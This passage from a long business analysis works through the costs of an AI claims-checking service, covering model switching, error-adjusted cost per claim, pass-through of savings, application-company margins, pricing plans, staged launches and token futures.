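or 3.6 months. A service with 100,000 claims a year would need three years, by which time the new model would probably be obsolete.

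A short payback time does not always justify moving to a cheaper model. If an even better model is due in three months and would cut the cost to $0.20, the operator has four options for the coming year.

| Plan | Cost of moving | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the present model | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Move now, then stay | $30,000 | $300,000 | $330,000 |
| Move now and again in three months | $60,000 | $225,000 | $285,000 |
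| Skip today's model and move in three months | $30,000 | $250,000 | $280,000 |

Skipping today's model is the cheapest option, because moving to it would save only $25,000 before the next one replaced it. However, skipping it saves just $5,000 compared with moving twice, and only if the better model arrives on time. If that model does not arrive and the operator then moves to today's model, waiting will have cost $25,000. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the operator is at least 83% sure that the better model will arrive on time and deliver the expected saving.

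Moving at every release is much more wasteful. If a slightly cheaper model came out each month, twelve moves would cost $360,000 a year, nearly as much as the service's whole inference bill. To find a better interval, let c be the cost per task after the latest move and g the yearly fall in the log of the lowest available cost. After t years, the operator pays roughly cgt too much for each task. If it moves every τ years, its moves and overpayments together cost about

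$$\frac{M}{\tau} + \frac{qcg\tau}{2}$$

a year, which is lowest when

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2M}{qcg}}$$

If costs fall threefold a year, the claims service should move to a cheaper model about every four and a half months while a claim costs $0.40, and about every nine months once it costs $0.10. Each move saves less per claim as claims get cheaper, so the moves should become less frequent. If better preparation cut the cost of a move to $7,500, the best interval between moves would halve.

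The break-even forecasts left out the cost of moving to cheaper models. If cheaper models arrive every six months and inference costs fall fivefold a year, the service moves twice before it becomes profitable, which adds $60,000 to a loss of $324,000.

Some moves are unavoidable because suppliers withdraw old models. OpenAI gave Tursio a year's notice for GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview, and Verint has had to replace models about every 12 months. If the claims service's current model will shut down in nine months, the operator will have to pay for a move by then anyway. Moving now starts the savings earlier at little extra cost, unless it leads to an additional move later.

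### When the cheaper model costs more

List prices are an unreliable guide to which model is cheaper to run. Chen and colleagues found that in about a third of comparisons between reasoning models, the model with the lower list price cost more to run, as discussed in *The Price of Thinking* (2026). Real costs still vary enough to make looking for a cheaper model worthwhile. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the average task cost $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 on the open-weight model GLM.

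Cost per completed task includes the failures that the service detects and retries, but not the wrong findings that it sends to insurers. Let e be the share of completed claims with a serious error, and h the cost of putting one right. The full cost of a claim is then

$$v + e \times h$$

Suppose a serious error takes an examiner 24 minutes to correct, at $50 an hour, so h is $20. If 1% of the old model's findings have such an error, a claim costs $0.60 including corrections. If the new model's error rate is 2%, a claim costs $0.70, ten cents more than with the old model. The new model saves money only if its error rate is less than half a percentage point above the old model's.

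These costs are easy to miss because they appear in other budgets. tianpan.co's *Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026) points out that many companies count tokens per call rather than per finished request. A request that fails on the cheap model and then succeeds on the expensive one is recorded as two ordinary calls. If a person has to step in, the cost appears under salaries or in lost customers.

An operator can avoid some of these failures by giving the cheap model only the easier work. The legal AI company Harvey uses GLM-5.2 for routine tasks and lets it call Anthropic's Fable 5 when a task is too hard, according to 锦缎. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.08 an attempt and completes 70% of claims. The other 30% go to the present model, where they cost $0.80 each because they are harder than average. The average claim then costs $0.32, compared with $0.40 on the present model alone. This works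 only if the cheap model can identify the claims it cannot handle. If it gives wrong answers instead of passing those claims on, the operator pays less for inference but more for corrections.

### Testing a new model and moving over

The operator already has 200 past claims for its quarterly cost test. They are enough to reject a poor candidate, but the decision to approve a good one may depend on half a percentage point of serious errors, which 200 claims are too few to detect. Suppose that on 3% of claims, exactly one of the two models makes a serious error. Running both models on the same 5,000 claims would measure the difference in their serious error rates to within about half a point. At $0.40 and $0.30 a claim, that costs $3,500, a small part of the $30,000.

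The test set should contain difficult claims as well as typical ones. Tursio found that its existing tests covered only work it already did, so it built a new set of 110 questions from customers' real use. The hardest included questions that earlier models had failed and questions that didn't state the whole request.

Verint's procedure saves effort by running the easiest checks first. It starts with models that have passed its security and cost checks and drops those that can't produce the required format. It then compares the rest with the old model, whose quality customers already accept, and drops any that are slower, less accurate or more likely to refuse to answer. On Verint's own test questions, the small model Nova Micro was about nine percentage points less accurate than the old one. After these checks, Verint corrects the style of the remaining models' answers and chooses on price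 and quality. For most of the work, it picked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that was cheaper and more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku.

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many companies use another model as a grader. Graders also make mistakes. On Verint's own test questions, the best one accepted 90.5% of right answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. People can grade a sample to measure these two rates. If a is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, b the share of wrong answers it accepts and m the share it accepts overall, the true share of right answers is

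$$p = \frac{m - b}{a - b}$$

If Verint's grader accepted 85% of the old model's answers and 80% of the new one's, the true shares would be about 90% and 80%. The real gap would be nearly twice the measured gap. Casey and colleagues use a fuller version of this correction that also allows for the small size of the graded sample.

A candidate that passes can first be tested on live claims without sending its findings to insurers, which adds $0.30 a claim. The operator can then give it 1% of the traffic, about 830 claims a month, which is enough to reveal format errors and slow responses. At 10% of the traffic, a model that makes one percentage point more serious errors would cause about 83 extra errors a month, which would cost about $1,700 to correct. If the operator had moved all the traffic at once, the corrections would have cost about $17,000. Before each increase, the operator should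 compare the full cost of a claim on both models and switch back if the new model's cost exceeds a limit set in advance.

An operator can return to the old model only if it is still on sale and the operator has kept the prompts, supplier account and security approval for it. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer pays once for each supplier, from transaction costs, which it pays at every switch. Adapting prompts is mostly a learning cost, so returning to the old model should be cheap. A volume contract with the new supplier would make returning expensive, so the operator should not sign one until the new model has handled all the traffic for a few months. If the old model is about to shut down, the operator needs another approved model to fall back on.

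## Working out who keeps the savings

A cheaper model raises the claims service's profit only while insurers keep paying $0.40 a claim. Rivals can rent the same model at the same price, so once a claim costs $0.20 to check, a rival can charge $0.30 and still make money. The operator then has to match that price or lose insurers. Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a cost reduction that reaches customers as a lower price, and the operator keeps the rest.

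The operator's early losses do not help it in this competition. A rival that launches at break-even can set its price without having to recover early losses.

### Whether the early loss comes back

At the fivefold rate, the service loses $145,000 before it breaks even at 6.8 months. If no rival forces the price below $0.40, its total profit T years after launch, ignoring interest, is

$$\Pi(T) = q\left[vT - \frac{c}{g}\left(1 - e^{-gT}\right)\right]$$

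After a year, a claim costs $0.20 and the service has earned back $48,000, which leaves it $97,000 down. It breaks even at T ≈ 1.39, about 17 months after launch.

Now suppose competition holds the price to at most 1.25 times the inference cost, and volume stays at a million claims a year. This makes no difference until the cost falls to $0.32 (0.40/1.25), which happens 8.5 months after launch. Between break-even and that date, the service earns about $5,800. After that, it earns a quarter of the inference cost on each claim, which is 8 cents at first and shrinks fivefold a year. All its later profit adds up to

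$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{0.08}{1.609} \approx \$49{,}700$$

The service therefore earns about $55,000 after break-even and never recovers the other $90,000, however long it runs.

A faster fall in cost would not change this outcome. If competition limits the price to m times the inference cost, total profit after break-even is $qv\ln m/g$. The early loss is also inversely proportional to g, so g cancels out when the two are compared. The operator recovers its loss only if

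$$\ln m > \frac{c - v}{v} - \ln\frac{c}{v} = 1.5 - 0.92 = 0.58$$

which means charging at least 1.79 times the inference cost. That is a gross margin of 44%, while a price of 1.25 times cost gives 20%.

Lower prices may also bring in more claims. If demand has a price elasticity of one, revenue stays at $400,000 a year as the price falls, and a fifth of that, $80,000 a year, is profit. When the price starts to fall, the service still has $139,000 of its loss to recover. Recovering it takes another 1.74 years, until about two and a half years after launch.

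But by then the price would be 2.4 cents and insurers would have to send 16.5 million claims a year. Insurers have a limited number of claims, and if total volume stopped growing once it had doubled, later profit would total about $90,000, too little to cover the loss. Even with no limit on volume, the operator would never recover the loss at an elasticity below about 0.64.

| Highest price rivals allow | Volume | Profit after break-even | Loss recovered |
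|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 throughout | Constant | No limit | After 17 months |
| 2 times cost | Constant | $172,000 | After 23 months |
| 1.25 times cost | Constant | $55,000 | Never |
| 1.25 times cost | Grows with the price fall, at most doubles | $90,000 | Never |
| 1.25 times cost | Grows with the price fall, no limit | No limit | After 29 months |

### What AI application companies have earned

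*Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reports that software companies routinely have gross margins of 70–80%. Companies that build on rented models have generally earned much less, but their figures are hard to compare because most are private and publish no detailed accounts, and they differ in how they account for free users. Suppose a company receives $100 from customers and spends $70 on inference for them and $40 on inference for free users. Its gross margin is 30% if it books the $40 as marketing and −10% if it counts the $40 as a cost of serving customers.

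The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* reports that some start-ups, including the coding assistant Cursor, book part of their inference costs as marketing. Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, so it spent $1.23 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. If that figure leaves out the inference booked as marketing, the full cost was higher.

By April, Cursor's margin was slightly positive. TechCrunch's *Cursor in talks to raise $2B+ at $50B valuation* credits Cursor's own model, Composer, and cheaper outside models such as China's Kimi. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that large business accounts were profitable by then while individual accounts still lost money. But Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, written after the April deal, puts the margin at about −20%. That figure may be older or may include more of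 the inference costs.

Replit sells a tool that builds software from plain-English requests. According to The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents*, its margin moved between −14% and 36% during 2025 because its model bills rose along with its revenue. *Why Replit's $9B Valuation Looks Cheap*, a post by the billing-software company Lago, puts the margin at about 23% across all customers in mid-2025 and relays a claim by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that business accounts earn over 80%. In TechCrunch's *Replit's Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal*, from May 2026, Masad says Replit's gross margin has been positive for more than a year. That fits the −14% figure only if the low point came in early 2025.

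Sacra reports that Lovable's gross margin was 36% in May 2025 and that the company aimed for 65% in the second half of 2026. The 36% depends on whether Lovable counts the cost of serving people who build and host applications for free. Fortune's (2026) summary of OpenAI's accounts implies a gross margin of 43% for 2025, ten points above the estimate from AI After Hours. Different treatment of ChatGPT's free users could produce a gap of that size.

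The legal AI company Harvey had the sharpest reversal in gross margin. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that it fell from about 50% to −50% by June because of model costs. Harvey's direct costs rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 for every dollar of revenue, even though the price of a given level of performance was falling. The margin became positive again after Harvey built its own model on the open-weight Kimi K3.

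The assumed price of 1.25 times cost is not especially harsh by these companies' standards, since its 20% margin is close to Replit's in mid-2025. The 44% margin that the claims service needs is higher than any company-wide margin here except Harvey's before its costs rose. These companies' direct costs also include items such as hosting, so their margins on inference alone would be somewhat higher.

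### Flat subscriptions and heavy users

Some of these losses came from how the companies charged. A flat subscription brings in the same revenue however much a customer uses the product. Dotan traces the biggest part of Cursor's losses in 2025 to a group of individual developers who used far more than their subscriptions covered. Business customers, who paid for each seat and for usage, were much more profitable.

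The claims service could have the same problem. Suppose it charges each of its 20 insurers a flat $20,000 a year, which is $0.40 a claim at 50,000 claims each. If inference costs $0.20 a claim, the service expects to receive $400,000 and spend $200,000. If one insurer rechecks its archive and sends 1.5 million claims instead of 50,000, the inference bill rises to $490,000 and the service loses $90,000.

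Raising everyone's fee to $24,500 would cover the bill, but the other 19 insurers would then pay 49 cents a claim. They could move to a rival that charges 40 cents, leaving the operator with only the customer whose usage costs more than the fee. The average cost per customer is therefore a poor basis for a flat fee when customers can choose how much to use.

In June 2025, Cursor changed its $20 plan from a limited number of requests to $20 of computing at the model suppliers' own rates, or about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to the jobs site Simplify. Some users ran out after a few prompts and received unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive apologised for the poor communication and offered refunds for surprise charges between 16 June and 4 July. A company in Cursor's position probably had to charge for use, but customers who had planned around a fixed bill had reason to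 be angry.

Other companies have made similar changes. Monetization Memo's *$1 Billion in Revenue and Losing Money* describes how Warp, which makes a terminal for developers, replaced its older plans on 30 October 2025 with one that costs $20 a month and includes 1,500 credits. Replit introduced a $100 plan in February 2026 and cut its basic one from $25 to $20. Masad had acknowledged that inference cost more than customers were paying under Replit's earlier prices. According to Komo's *AI software engineering*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, now bills smaller customers in dollars for use beyond their quota. It used to bill them in its own compute units, which larger customers still use.

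Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, charges for outcomes, such as resolved conversations. The claims service does much the same when it charges only for completed claims. The pricing plan determines who pays when use or costs are higher than expected.

| Plan | More tasks than expected | More tokens per task | More failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Operator | Operator | Operator |
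| Tokens at a fixed markup | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Fee per attempt | Customer | Operator | Customer |
| Fee per result | Customer | Operator | Operator |

Credits combine these plans. Until a customer's credits run out, the operator receives the same monthly fee however much the customer uses, but the allowance limits how much the operator can lose. TSE describes this as a maximum-spend plan and notes that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, lets users exceed their allowance at a fixed price per request.

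The pricing plan also determines who benefits first when a model gets cheaper. Under Cursor's 2025 plan, customers automatically got more requests for their $20 when the supplier's rates fell. With a fee per result, the operator keeps the saving until a rival or a contract renewal forces the price down. Credits are less transparent because the operator decides how many a task uses. If a task still takes ten credits after the operator's cost of running it has halved, the operator has kept the saving without changing its advertised price.

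A fee per result is therefore attractive to an operator that expects costs to fall. If insurers signed at $0.40 for two years with no price review, the service would recover its loss after 17 months, whatever rivals charged. Insurers that follow token prices will probably ask for a review. The two sides must also agree on what counts as a result. If insurers refused to pay for the 5% of findings they overturned, the operator would receive $0.38 per completed claim instead of $0.40.

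Charging for use gives customers a reason to economise. The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* (October 2026) reports that large companies are capping employees' use, choosing smaller models and sending only the hardest requests to expensive ones. An operator that passes on all its costs may therefore keep its percentage margin but earn less.

### When a model supplier sells the same application

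Suppliers can also become rivals, and they pay less for tokens than their customers do. Suppose the operator charges $0.25 to check a claim and pays the supplier $0.20 for the tokens, which cost the supplier $0.10 to serve. The supplier could sell claim checks itself for $0.20 and make $0.10 on each, while the operator would make nothing at that price.

But the supplier already makes ten cents per claim by selling the tokens. If it took over the claim at $0.25, it would make fifteen cents, so it would gain only the operator's five cents, or $50,000 a year on a million claims. From that, it would have to pay for building the application and selling it to insurers. If the operator charged $0.40, the gain would be $200,000. High margins therefore attract suppliers. A supplier also has more reason to compete when it expects to lose a customer to another model, because it would then have no token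 sales to give up.

Coding was a large enough market to justify Anthropic's entry. According to 鲍's *"AI编程新贵"Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of Cursor, the company's purchases once made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. Before releasing its own coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic privately assured Cursor that it was mainly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf, another coding company, during talks over Windsurf's sale.

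Suppliers with other large businesses can even sell at a loss. The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) points out that Microsoft can bundle Copilot with its other developer tools, while Google and Amazon can sell coding assistants cheaply to attract cloud customers. Such a rival could keep the market price below an operator's own inference cost, and the operator would then never break even.

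A supplier may also stop selling to an operator. A manager at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told Au Yeung (2025), a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, that he worried Google might cut off Cursor's access to its models and build its own version. OpenAI, not Google, decided to cut Cursor off, after SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date and withheld future models in the meantime. It relied on a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership, and said it did so because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

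OpenAI also had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex. But it gave up a lot of revenue, since Cursor was among its five largest customers at the start of the year. Cursor could carry on partly because it already offered Grok 4.5, built with its new owner's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). An operator that plans to sell its company should check whether its supply contract has a clause that lets the supplier withdraw after a sale.

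Application companies have kept growing despite competition from suppliers. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported in August that revenue was surging at Cognition and several others. Cognition (2026) announced on 3 December that its annualised revenue had risen from nearly $900 million in September to over $1.4 billion. This growth has not necessarily brought profit. Channel Insider's *Cognition Hits $48B Valuation as Demand for Devin Surges* relays a projection that Cognition would use up about $800 million of cash in 2026, much of it on leased computing.

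Customers can also build an application themselves. *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) lists this among the threats to application companies, because coding agents have made it cheaper. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year that pays $0.40 for a check costing $0.20 could save at most $10,000 a year, too little to employ someone to maintain the software. An insurer with a million claims could save $200,000 and might well build its own. The largest customers are therefore most able to demand a lower price.

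### What can protect a margin

The operator can charge more than a rival if an insurer would lose something by leaving. Suppose an insurer with 50,000 claims a year would have to spend $7,500 to connect its systems to a rival, and expects to use the rival's service for three years. Spread over 150,000 claims, that is five cents each, so the operator can charge up to five cents more per claim than the rival.

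Those five cents do not shrink as tokens get cheaper, whereas a percentage markup does. If rivals sold at cost and every insurer would pay five cents a claim to avoid switching, the operator would recover its $145,000 about three and a half years after launch. At ten cents, it would take about 25 months. The advantages that application companies claim over their rivals matter to the extent that customers would pay a premium like this for them.

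Proprietary data has value to some buyers. Sacra writes that SpaceX's AI division wanted Cursor's records of how developers edit and complete code, which it needed to build a competitive coding model. But Cursor was losing money serving customers while it collected them. The data improved Cursor's margin only once the company had a cheaper model of its own, and cheaper outside models also contributed to the improvement. A collection of difficult claims would protect the claims service's margin only if it lowered the cost per claim or the error rate.

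Integration has better support, though the evidence favours established companies. *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a survey by the investment bank KeyBanc in which software firms adding AI to existing products had higher profit margins than firms built around AI. The median AI-first firm had a margin of −12% in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation. That measure counts salaries and marketing as expenses, so faster-growing firms would look worse on it even if they earned as much from each customer. The established firms also still sell high-margin conventional software. Rike and Buchanan note that such firms already hold customers' records, and a company that runs an insurer's claims system could add a checker without connecting anything.

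A company may also be able to charge more if it offers a wide range of connected services. Masad says Replit is slightly more expensive than its rivals but handles hosting, databases and security as well as code. Most of its users cannot program, so they would find these services hard to replace. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but it is consistent with Replit's positive margin.

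The evidence is weakest for regulatory approval as a way to keep the savings. Approval can keep rivals out while they wait for their own, as Verint's checks kept many models off its list, but the protection ends once a rival passes. Harvey sells to lawyers, whose profession is closely regulated, and its margin still collapsed when model costs rose.

Other cases also provide evidence that customers' trust brings in business. *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the American insurer Guardian Life will use Sierra for about a million calls a year about dental benefits, along with payments and claim checks. Cognition says Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers. Lovable's existing customers were spending more in November 2025 than before, even after accounting for those who left.

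None of this shows that trusted companies can charge more. Cursor and Replit report higher margins on business accounts, which suggests that they can, but business customers may just use less for each dollar they pay. Trust can also help a competitor. Once an insurer has let Sierra's agents into its systems to handle phone calls, Sierra could offer to check claims as well, and the operator of the claims service would be the newcomer.

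The operator can test how well it is protected from rivals when contracts come up for renewal. If insurers renew at $0.40 a claim after a rival offered $0.35, the operator's service is worth at least five cents a claim more to them than the rival's. If they ask for a matching price, the operator should plan on the lower price.

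## Launching in stages with a limit on losses

An operator that fears it will never recover its early losses can launch in stages. It can build the service, try it on a few claims, sell it to a limited number of insurers, and open it to everyone only once a claim makes money. Before it starts, it can decide how much it is willing to lose at each stage. For the claims service, the limits might look like this.

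| Stage | Claims a year | Spending limit | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | None | $300,000, half of it held back until the first quarterly test | A model on sale meets the insurers' standard on past claims |
| Pilot | 50,000 | $10,000 of losses | About 80% of live attempts succeed, insurers buy at $0.40, and a claim costs under $0.70 |
| Limited sale | 250,000 | $20,000 of losses | A completed claim costs less than $0.40 |
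| Full launch | 1,000,000 | $10,000 of losses in any month | |

Suppose again that the service is ready today and its costs fall fivefold a year. A three-month pilot would lose about $5,300, and a limited sale from then until break-even would lose another $9,800. The total is about a tenth of the $145,000 a full launch would lose. An operator that stayed at the pilot's 5% of volume until break-even would lose about $7,000.

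The limits are about twice the expected losses, so an ordinary delay would not end the project. They also cap losses if the forecast is badly wrong. If the cost per claim stayed at $1.00, the pilot would lose $2,500 a month and reach its limit after four months. If the cost fell to $0.67 and stayed there, the limited sale would reach its limit in about three and a half months.

### What a pilot can find out

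Tests on past claims can be misleading. Fergal Reid is chief AI officer at Intercom, a software company whose AI agent, Fin, answers customers' support questions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, he says his team has often seen a new technique do well on old conversations and then do worse with real customers, whose messages are too untidy for any test set to reproduce. Intercom therefore runs very large live trials to detect changes as small as a tenth of a percentage point in the share of questions Fin resolves, which takes three to four million conversations for each version. The claims pilot would handle about 28,000 claims by break-even, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.3 points if they were split between two versions.

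One month of the pilot would cover about 4,200 claims, enough to measure an 80% success rate to within about 1.2 points. A full launch would process that many claims in a day and a half, so measuring the success rate is not in itself a reason to start small. But however many claims the service handles, examiners need weeks to discover that a finding was wrong, and insurers need weeks to decide whether the checks are worth paying for. Waiting a month for those answers costs about $45,000 at full volume and $2,200 at 5% of it.

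The difference grows if the results are bad. Suppose examiners' corrections show after a month that only half of the attempts were good enough. A completed claim then costs $1.60 instead of $1.00, and the operator has lost $4,600 in the pilot. With a full launch, the operator would have lost $91,000 by then and had to apologise to 20 insurers.

### When to expand, pause or stop

The operator should open the service fully when the measured cost of a completed claim, including human checks and corrections, drops below $0.40. The earlier rule for the best launch date gave $0.37 because the operator could still save interest by delaying the $300,000 set-up cost. Once it has spent that money, it no longer has that reason to wait. If a rival has already offered insurers $0.35, the threshold falls to $0.35.

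The company should pause if two quarterly tests in a row show costs falling more slowly than the slowest rate in its plan. At that rate, a claim would cost $0.88 after one quarter and $0.77 after two. Pausing means keeping volume where it is and signing no new insurers at $0.40 until a later test shows progress.

Closing the service at that point would be too hasty. If suitable cheaper models arrive at random, twice a year on average, the chance that none arrives in a given six months is 37%. Zhu's price index did not fall between January and July 2026, and OpenAI began its large price cuts on 30 July. An operator that had closed after two flat quarters could have missed them by a few weeks.

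The reason to stop is weak demand at the price the operator plans to charge later. Moving to a new model twice a year costs $60,000, which is the revenue from 150,000 claims at $0.40 each. If the price trial suggests that insurers will send fewer claims than that, the service would lose money even if tokens were free.

The operator should write these conditions down before launch and give someone outside the project the power to enforce them. If the forecast assumes that costs fall at a constant rate, it will put break-even 6.8 months away whenever a claim still costs $1.00, so the service's managers can honestly ask for another six months each time the last six run out.

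### Lowering the cost in the meantime

Several measures can cut the loss before cheaper models arrive. The token prices in the example already include every discount available to the claims service. The next table therefore shows a different operator with the same workload, which pays the list price of GPT-6.2 Sol and has not yet used any discounts.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists Sol's cached input at $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate. On OpenAI's latest price list, storing text for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and storing it for 12 hours costs 2.5 times. The same list shows discounts of 30% for background requests that can take up to two hours and 40% for those that can take up to eight.

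| Measure | Cost of a completed claim | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | |
| Cache the claim file for 30 minutes | $0.59 | Little, if the rounds follow quickly |
| Accept a two-hour wait | $0.70 | Up to 20 hours for ten rounds |
| Accept an eight-hour wait | $0.60 | Up to 80 hours for ten rounds |
| Cache for 12 hours and accept an eight-hour wait | $0.39 | Up to 80 hours for ten rounds |
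| Send half the work to GPT-6 Luna | $0.53 | Probably some accuracy |

These waits are for ten rounds sent as separate requests, so a delay that seems harmless for one request can hold up a claim for more than three days. Long waits also make caching less useful, because text stored for 30 minutes may be gone before the next round begins. The $0.39 figure depends on the 40% discount applying to cached text too, and on the file staying in the cache throughout. Even so, this operator might break even today if its insurers would accept the delays.

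In September, OpenAI charged half the standard price for slower processing on GPT-6 Sol and twice the standard price for its fast mode. An insurer that requires its data to stay in one region pays 10% more on recent models.

Using a cheaper model for easy work can save more, at some risk to quality. Franzen suggests Luna, whose tokens cost a twentieth as much as Sol's, for routine extraction and summarising. Newsroom America reports that Sol came within half a point of the stronger Astra on one coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. The figures are OpenAI's own, and a small difference between its two best models in coding is weak evidence of how well Luna would read a claimant's letter, so the operator has to test that on its own claims.

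Usage caps limit how many tasks lose money, and they can lower the cost of each one. If a fifth of claims always fail, an operator that gives up after five attempts pays $1.80 per completed claim, as calculated earlier. Giving up after two would reduce that to $1.20. But if failures were random, stopping after two attempts would leave 4% of claims unfinished, even though further attempts could have completed them.

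Finally, the operator can begin with the customers who gain the most. Suppose some insurers have complicated claims and would pay $1.20 for each check. At today's cost of $1.00 a check, checking 50,000 such claims a year would earn a profit of $10,000, whereas selling the same number of checks at $0.40 would lose $30,000. Serving these insurers wouldn't show the operator how much demand there is at $0.40, so it still needs a few ordinary customers in its pilot.

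### Committing to a year of tokens

A supplier may offer a discount to an operator that promises to buy a year's worth of tokens. Suppose the discount is 30% and the operator needs a million claims' worth at today's $1.00 each, spread evenly over the year. The commitment costs $700,000. If the price falls smoothly by a factor of five over the year, paying as it goes costs

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1 - 1/5}{\ln 5} \approx \$497{,}000$$

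so the discount leaves the operator about $203,000 worse off.

| Fall in price over the year | Paying as one goes | Commitment at 30% off |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $965,000 | $700,000 |
| 40% | $783,000 | $700,000 |
| Threefold | $607,000 | $700,000 |
| Fivefold | $497,000 | $700,000 |
| Tenfold | $391,000 | $700,000 |

The commitment is cheaper if the price falls by less than about 53% over the year. The price of an existing model fell only 7% a year in Zhu's data, so an operator that could not change models anyway should usually take the discount. The choice is also closer if prices fall in steps. An operator that can move to a cheaper model only after six months would pay $724,000 without the commitment, even at the fivefold rate, which is slightly more than with it.

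Shorter commitments need smaller discounts to be worthwhile. If prices fall fivefold a year, a one-year commitment needs a discount of more than 50%, but 18% is enough for a three-month commitment.

The operator avoids much of the risk if it commits to spending a sum of money rather than buying a particular model's tokens, and can spend that money on newer models at their own discounted prices. It should then commit only to what it would spend if prices fell quickly. If prices fall at the tenfold rate and the discount is 30%, that is about $270,000. Intercom offers its own customers similar flexibility. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes contracts that let customers use a year's allowance at any time, keep their discount when they exceed it, and move money from staff licences to AI.

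A commitment can also be worth its price if it guarantees capacity during a shortage. Once a claim costs $0.40, a year's commitment at 30% off costs $81,000 more than paying as you go at the fivefold rate. Each insurer is worth about $28,000 in profit over two years, so the guarantee has to keep about three insurers from leaving to cover that difference. An operator whose contracts penalize late work might well accept that, but it has no reason to during a pilot, when it can process fewer claims instead.

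### Futures on chips and tokens

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. If operators could buy futures on tokens, they could protect themselves against a wrong price forecast. Suppose the tokens for one claim cost $1.00 today, and traders expect them to cost $0.45 in six months. The operator buys a contract at $0.45. If the price is still $1.00 when the contract ends, the operator receives $0.55 a claim, and if the price has dropped to $0.30, the operator pays $0.15. Either way, the operator's cost is $0.45 a claim. The futures price already includes the fall that traders expect, unlike a discount commitment, which starts from today's price.

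Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, proposes a futures contract based on a unit called the Standard Inference Token. In simulations of a surge in demand, the contract reduced the volatility of companies' computing costs by 62–78%. The simulations assume that prices jump and then return to normal, as electricity prices do, but Xing concedes that token prices have so far mostly fallen.

Defining the unit may be harder than Xing suggests. He treats tokens of equal capability as interchangeable, but notes that their prices can differ more than tenfold between suppliers. Models also use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. A contract tied to one model would miss most of the price decline. Tying it to a level of capability instead would mean relying on benchmarks whose questions may have leaked.

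Token futures still seem to be only a proposal. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that on 20 October an advocacy group asked the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to allow contracts on token prices and GPU rents.

Futures on GPU rents are closer to trading. The exchange operator CME planned to launch two on 5 October, each covering a month's rent of one type of Nvidia chip, according to 新京报's *全球首个算力期货即将登场，AI行业定价权或面临洗牌* (2026). It missed that date. In November the US regulator, the CFTC, extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading cannot start before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The CFTC worries that rental prices are opaque and that a few large suppliers could manipulate them. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*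 (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive has complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product.

Futures on GPU rents would suit an operator that runs an open-weight model on rented chips. They would protect the claims service poorly, because GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. If rents fell and the supplier did not cut its token prices, the service's operator would lose money on the futures and save nothing on tokens.

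### A launch that paid off and one that had to change its price

Intercom's AI product Fin launched below cost and later became profitable. In the forum thread *Thoughts on Fin pricing* (May 2023), customers objected to a planned price of $1.90 per resolved question, which they understood to be Intercom's own cost. One wrote that a human could do the work for that much, and another could not justify paying more than 25 to 50 cents.

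Intercom cut the price to $0.99. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told The Cognitive Revolution that a resolution cost $1.21 at launch and that the margin turned positive "pretty quickly". By May 2025 he was calling margins "very, very healthy", according to TBPN Digest's *Eoghan McCabe on Intercom's AI agent Fin* (2025). Intercom says more than 7,000 teams now use Fin.

Fin was much closer to break-even than the claims service. Its cost had to fall by only 18%, which takes about six weeks at the fivefold rate and less than five months at 40% a year. By the earlier loss formula, with a million resolutions a year and costs falling at the fivefold rate, Fin would have lost about $13,000 before break-even, compared with $145,000 for the claims service.

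Fin's success came from resolving more questions as well as from cheaper tokens. Its resolution rate rose by more than 30 percentage points to 65%. Reid attributes only a few of those points to better models, and the rest came mainly from Intercom's work on how Fin finds and uses information. At a constant cost per conversation, the higher rate alone would have cut the cost of a resolution from $1.21 to $0.65 or less. But Fin now does more work per question, which used up part of the saving.

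The figures are McCabe's own, and Intercom had an established software business to pay for the early losses. Companies whose launches fail have little reason to publish their cost per task.

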